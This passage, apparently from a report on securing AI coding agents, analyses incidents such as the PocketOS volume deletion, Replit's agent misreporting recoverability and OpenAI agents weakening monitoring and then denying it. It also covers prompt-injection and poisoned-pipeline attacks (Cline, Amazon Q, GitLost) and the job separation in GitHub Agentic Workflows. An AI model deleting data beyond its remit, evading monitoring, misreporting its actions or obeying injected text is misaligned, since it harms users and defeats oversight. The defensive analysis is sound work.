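In the Karakun and Amazon cases, the agent acted under a person's identity. The server attributed the Karakun agent's actions to the developer's account, so any exception that let the developer push directly would have applied to the agent too. Giving the agent its own account, with no right to bypass the rules, fixes this and makes the records clearer. A separate account takes some setup, and the agent will stop more often to ask for access it lacks.

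Narrow credentials help less when the task is destructive. If the online shop asks an agent to delete old staging volumes, the agent needs permission to delete volumes. The shop can limit that permission to staging, but it also needs an authorization that names the volumes and a delay that gives it time to recover from a wrong choice.

### Why an apology is not evidence of cause

Crane asked the agent to explain the PocketOS deletion. It replied that it had guessed instead of verifying and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents this as a written confession. Tom's Hardware reports that Replit's agent similarly said it had "panicked instead of thinking".

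A model generates such a reply the same way as any other, from the text in front of it. By then, that text includes the deletion, the rules and the user's complaint, which is enough to write a convincing apology whatever the actual cause was. Suppose there are two possible causes. In C₁, the agent believed the volume belonged only to staging. In C₂, it never considered which environment the volume belonged to. If E is the apology, Bayes' rule gives

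P(C₁ | E) / P(C₂ | E) = [P(E | C₁) / P(E | C₂)] × [P(C₁) / P(C₂)].

If the model would probably write much the same apology in both cases, the first ratio on the right is close to 1, so the apology hardly changes the odds between the two causes.

When an agent confesses to a failure, the user has usually asked it to. Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin berated Replit's agent and had it write an apology letter to the company's support team.

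An experiment on an unrelated task supports this caution. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers asked six models to identify a teenager's writing, then revealed the right answer and asked them to explain their reasoning. The model that described its bias most fluently was also the most affected by it. The study concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as reports of how the model decided.

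In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's internal monitoring, and one of them later wrongly denied doing so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

An agent's account can help investigators find out what happened, as long as they check it. The agent in the Karakun case correctly reported that it had emptied and restored both branches, but it missed the deployment. Replit's agent wrongly said the data could not be recovered, and Lemkin might have lost the data by believing it. Investigators can use server logs to confirm which credential an agent used and what it deleted. To investigate why the agent acted as it did, they can replay the task several times, changing one factor at a time, such as the wording of a rule or the presence of a token.

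### Why incident reports give no failure rate

The number of reported incidents depends on much more than how often agents fail. If agents complete n sessions, each fails with probability p, someone notices a fraction d of the failures, and people publish a fraction s of those they notice, the expected number of reports is

R = n × p × d × s.

Incident reports show how many failures were published, but not what fraction of all failures that represents. Suppose there are ten reports from a million sessions. The failure rate could be 1 in 100,000 if people noticed and published every failure, or 1 in 1,000 if they noticed and published only 1% of them. The number of sessions is usually unknown as well.

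METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the largest collection here, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, drew 18 cases from its own tests, where staff picked the most interesting examples from a larger number of cheating attempts. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI post. Companies shared the last two anonymously. Anthropic may account for more of the public cases only because it published more detail, so the counts don't show that its agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

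METR also found that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. This finding offers limited reassurance, because a case that escaped monitoring would be unlikely to appear in the collection. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or chose not to report.

People can also disagree about whether an incident was an AI failure or a human mistake. In a later statement about outages at its online store, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal page. These reports also don't show whether agents are more dangerous than people with the same access, because nobody has published comparable figures.

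A team can still act on a single incident. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway could close the route the agent had used without knowing how often agents had taken it. A team that needs a failure rate, for example to decide how much review to pay for, would have to define failure in advance and log all its agents' sessions, including the uneventful ones.

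## Hostile text and compromised pipelines

The agents in the incidents above made mistakes. An attacker searches for an input that makes a safeguard fail and then uses it deliberately, so a test result means something different when there is an attacker. Let p(x) be the probability that an agent does harm after reading text x, and let f(x) be the frequency of x in ordinary work. The rate of accidental harm is the average Σ f(x)p(x). An attacker chooses x, so the rate of harm under attack is closer to the largest p(x).

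Suppose 999 of 1,000 hostile texts never work and one always does. A test that draws from them at random would measure a 0.1% success rate, but an attacker who finds the one that works succeeds every time. This is why the failure of all 720 hijack attempts in testing against Claude Code's auto mode didn't rule out the attack that Rehberger published later that month.

Attackers can also try many targets with little effort. On September 1, 2026, someone posted at least 83 hostile issues, pull requests and comments to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarizes The Register's report on the campaign. The security firm Radware found evidence that the attacker's commands ran in two cases, but couldn't tell whether any code had changed. Since each attempt takes so little effort, two successes may be enough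 to make such a campaign worthwhile.

### Prompt injection and poisoned pipeline execution

An agent in a pipeline may read bug reports, comments, test logs and outside packages written by strangers while it holds credentials that let it change code. *GitInject* (2026) defines prompt injection as an attack in which someone places hostile instructions in content that the agent is expected to process. The model receives them in the same prompt as the owner's instructions, and nothing in its design reliably separates the two. For example, a stranger might report a bug in the online shop's tax calculation and add a paragraph of instructions to the agent. The agent has to read the report to do its job, so the owner can't prevent the attack by withholding such reports.

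Pipelines without agents have a related problem. OWASP, a software security foundation, includes "poisoned pipeline execution" as CICD-SEC-4 in its 2022 list of ten pipeline risks. The attacker can change or propose files in the repository but has no access to the machines that build the software. In the basic form, described in Palo Alto Networks' *Direct Poisoned Pipeline Execution*, the attacker adds code or commands to the pipeline's configuration, and the pipeline runs them. MITRE's *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* (2025), an entry in a catalog of attack techniques, also covers attacks that change files the configuration refers to, such as scripts and tests, and attacks through pull requests from outsiders that a pipeline runs automatically.

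MITRE's main remedy is to keep pipelines from running unreviewed code, or to run it on an isolated machine without secrets. An agent with a shell makes this harder, because text that nobody regards as code can lead it to run commands. The September campaign relied on workflows that inserted a stranger's text into their own scripts. It needed no language model, and engineers can fix such workflows by making them handle the text only as data. A model has no equally reliable fix, because its job is to interpret text. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a finding that no defense against prompt injection catches every attack once attackers adapt to it. A team should therefore plan for an agent that sometimes follows a stranger's instructions.

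### Two confirmed attacks

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted incoming bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could open a report, and Claude could run shell commands. The workflow could read the code and write to issues but couldn't push code. However, it shared a cache, a store of files that later runs reuse, with the nightly release workflow, which held the credentials for publishing Cline. Someone who hijacked Claude could reach those credentials through the cache.

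Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the maintainers acted only after Khan published it on February 9. They removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing credentials, but they deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line version. The registry's management page showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. On February 17, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline that also installed an unrelated program.

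That program was harmless, and the maintainers released a corrected version after about eight hours. The incident affected only people who installed the altered command-line version. Rizwan treats the bug-report workflow as the source of the exposed token but doesn't establish when anyone took it.

The workflow's read-only access to the code worked as intended, but the separation failed between a job that strangers could influence and a job that could publish. The maintainers removed the agent workflow and stopped using the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials. They also replaced the long-lived npm token with a signing process that ties each release to a particular commit and workflow run. After revoking a credential, they now test that it no longer works instead of relying on the management page.

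The other attack, in July 2025, put malicious code into a release of the Amazon Q extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. The attacker got in through Amazon's build service rather than by hijacking an agent. The service automatically ran outsiders' pull requests, and AWS (2025) found that the attacker had used this to extract an access token for the repository. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) acknowledges that the token had more permissions than it should have had, which let the attacker commit code. The next release, version 1.84.0, automatically included that code.

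The attacker's syntax error kept the malicious code from running, so it changed nothing in customers' systems, but no gate had stopped the release. AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and added protections to the build service. It also advises customers not to build outsiders' pull requests automatically and to revoke any write permission that a build doesn't need. A protected branch that the token couldn't bypass might have caught the commit before release.

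### Separating the job that reads from the job that writes

In both attacks, a job that handled strangers' input could access a credential for changing or publishing the product. GitHub designed Agentic Workflows, a system for running coding agents in pipelines, to prevent that access. It became generally available on October 28, 2026, as Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*. An owner describes a task in plain English, and a compiler turns the description into an ordinary workflow. GitHub assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't (*Under the hood*, 2026), so the system divides the work among separate jobs.

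| Job | Runs a language model? | Handles strangers' text? | Can change the repository? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger check | No | No, only the identity of whoever started the run | No |
| Agent | Yes | Yes, unless a filter removes it | No |
| Threat detection | Yes | Yes, if the agent's output repeats it | No |
| Write | No | Only as data to store | Yes, within the permissions for that operation |

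No job in the default design both runs a model and has permission to write.

The trigger check is an ordinary program that confirms that the person who started the workflow has the required role. Pull requests from forks don't start the agent by default, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. But a trusted maintainer can start the agent on a stranger's bug report, so the check doesn't control whose text the agent reads. For public repositories, the system adds a filter that by default shows the agent only content from owners, members and collaborators, plus items that a trusted reviewer has approved. If the shop wants an agent to sort customers' bug reports, it has to relax this filter and rely on the later steps.

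The agent can read the repository but can't change it. It runs in a container, an isolated environment with network access only to listed addresses. Querying its language model requires a key, which the agent never receives and so can't leak. A separate program called a proxy holds the key and forwards the agent's requests. However, GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns against treating the proxy as a barrier to code already running in the container. Hijacked code could presumably send its own requests to the model, which is one reason to set a spending limit for each run.

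To change something, the agent adds a request in a fixed format, such as "add this comment to issue 40", to a list. Nothing on the list takes effect while the agent is running. Afterward, ordinary programs discard requests for any kind of operation the owner hasn't allowed, enforce limits such as three pull requests per run, and remove secrets and unwanted links.

The threat-detection job then uses a language model to look for malicious code and leaked secrets in the agent's output. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, so a text that fools one may well fool the other. But a fooled detector can't expand the agent's powers, because a request goes ahead only if both the ordinary programs and the detector accept it.

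Finally, jobs without a model carry out the accepted requests. The job that posts comments can write to issues but can't change code. The job that opens pull requests needs write access to the code, so the main branch still needs its own protection.

Suppose the shop allows its agent only to post comments and add labels, and an attacker writes a bug report that leads the agent to try to change the tax rate and publish the database password. The agent doesn't have the password, and the validation step discards its request to change the code. The agent can still post a misleading comment, but someone can delete it.

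The design makes agents slower and less flexible. An agent's writes wait until it has finished, so it can't open a pull request, read the check results and correct the code in one run. Owners can also weaken the separation. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs, so an owner who adds either should review it as carefully as any other code with access to credentials.

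### Whether hostile text can talk a gate round

A structural gate is a fixed program, so an attacker can't persuade it to ignore its rules as they might persuade a model. If the validation step allows three pull requests per run, it will reject a fourth however the request is worded. But like FORGE's guarantee, this protection covers only actions that reach the gate and assumes that the gate receives true facts. An attacker can still try to bypass the gate or give it false information.

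Checks are an obvious target because gates rely on their results. According to MITRE, a criminal group called TeamPCP inserted credential-stealing code into widely used development tools, including the security scanners Trivy and KICS. A worm then used tokens stolen from Trivy's users to publish itself in more than 46 npm packages. If a scanner is compromised, a gate can confirm that it reported a pass but not that the report is true. The scanner may also run in an environment that contains valuable credentials.

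Pinning each tool to an exact revision keeps a pipeline from automatically adopting a malicious update. GitHub's compiler does this for the components a workflow uses. Pinning doesn't help if the chosen revision is already compromised, and someone has to keep the tools up to date. Scanners should also run in jobs that can't publish anything.

Hostile text can also mislead the person who approves a change. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious package planted a rules file that led an agent to omit a change from its pull-request summary. Reviewers therefore need to read the changed lines themselves.

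An attack may also use only actions that the gate permits. In July 2026, Noma Security disclosed GitLost, a proof-of-concept attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows. A public issue steered an agent that could read private repositories and post public comments. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* attributes the danger to the combination of hostile input, broad read access and a public place to write. Read-only credentials prevented the agent from changing the private code but not from revealing it.

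A better output filter can't fully solve this, because Schneider showed that no monitor can enforce a rule like "reveal nothing about the private code." A monitor can instead enforce the stricter rule that an agent exposed to strangers' text never reads private repositories. That rule also blocks some useful work, such as comparing a public bug report with private code, but a person could handle those cases.

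The gate's rule can also be wrong. Researchers showed AWS that a filter meant to limit who could start builds in some of its public repositories was misconfigured. AWS checked its logs, found no sign that anyone else had exploited the error, and audited its other public projects. A team can test for such errors by trying to start a build from an account the filter should refuse.

### Isolation, access control and outdated checks

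The Cline workflow had suitable permissions but poor isolation, so a review of its permissions alone would have missed the problem. Rashidi's survey finds a similar split in the research. It sorts 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 into 17 categories, including isolation, which limits what an agent's programs can reach, and access control, which limits what its credentials allow. None of the five isolation papers and six access-control papers compares the two approaches on a shared benchmark, so a team can't tell from them which approach stops more attacks or how much protection using both adds.

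The Amazon Q attack required both weak isolation and excessive token permissions. Better isolation could have kept the build from exposing the token, and a read-only token would have been much less useful to the attacker.

Another group of papers studies facts that change between a check and the action that depends on it. For example, an agent may read a web page, decide what to do and act after the page has changed. Rashidi argues that a similar problem arises when a user approves an outside tool once and the tool's description later changes. The papers on these two problems don't cite each other, although checking again immediately before use could help with both. Tying an approval to exact content also guards against this kind of change. Softer measures have had limited success. On a benchmark of 66 tasks, combining rewritten prompts, monitoring and merged tools reduced the share of runs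 with such flaws from 12% to 8%.

An action can also happen before the check meant to control it. Rashidi confirmed two such flaws in Claude Code, both since patched. One let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project, and the other let a malicious project send out data, including access keys. The remedy is to do nothing with a project's contents until the user has decided whether to trust it.

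Rashidi also reports that every enforcement paper in the survey assumes its rules are correct, and that none studies mistakes in them. FORGE's test of machine-translated rules, described earlier, is a partial exception. ShellSieve, a study cited in the survey, found that 69.0% to 98.6% of 1,709 published lists of forbidden commands were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. But such lists are a weaker kind of rule than a list of permitted operations, like the one in GitHub's design, which doesn't have to anticipate every way of wording a forbidden command.

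The gaps in the research may be smaller than they look. Rashidi's search was not exhaustive, eight of the 17 categories contain a single paper, and a missing citation is only indirect evidence that researchers overlooked related work.

A team can still examine its whole pipeline by assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent and listing everything the agent's job can read, write or leave behind for another job, including caches and build files. It can then do the same for each job that uses those files. This review doesn't require a working attack, and it could have revealed the route from Cline's bug reports to its publishing credentials.
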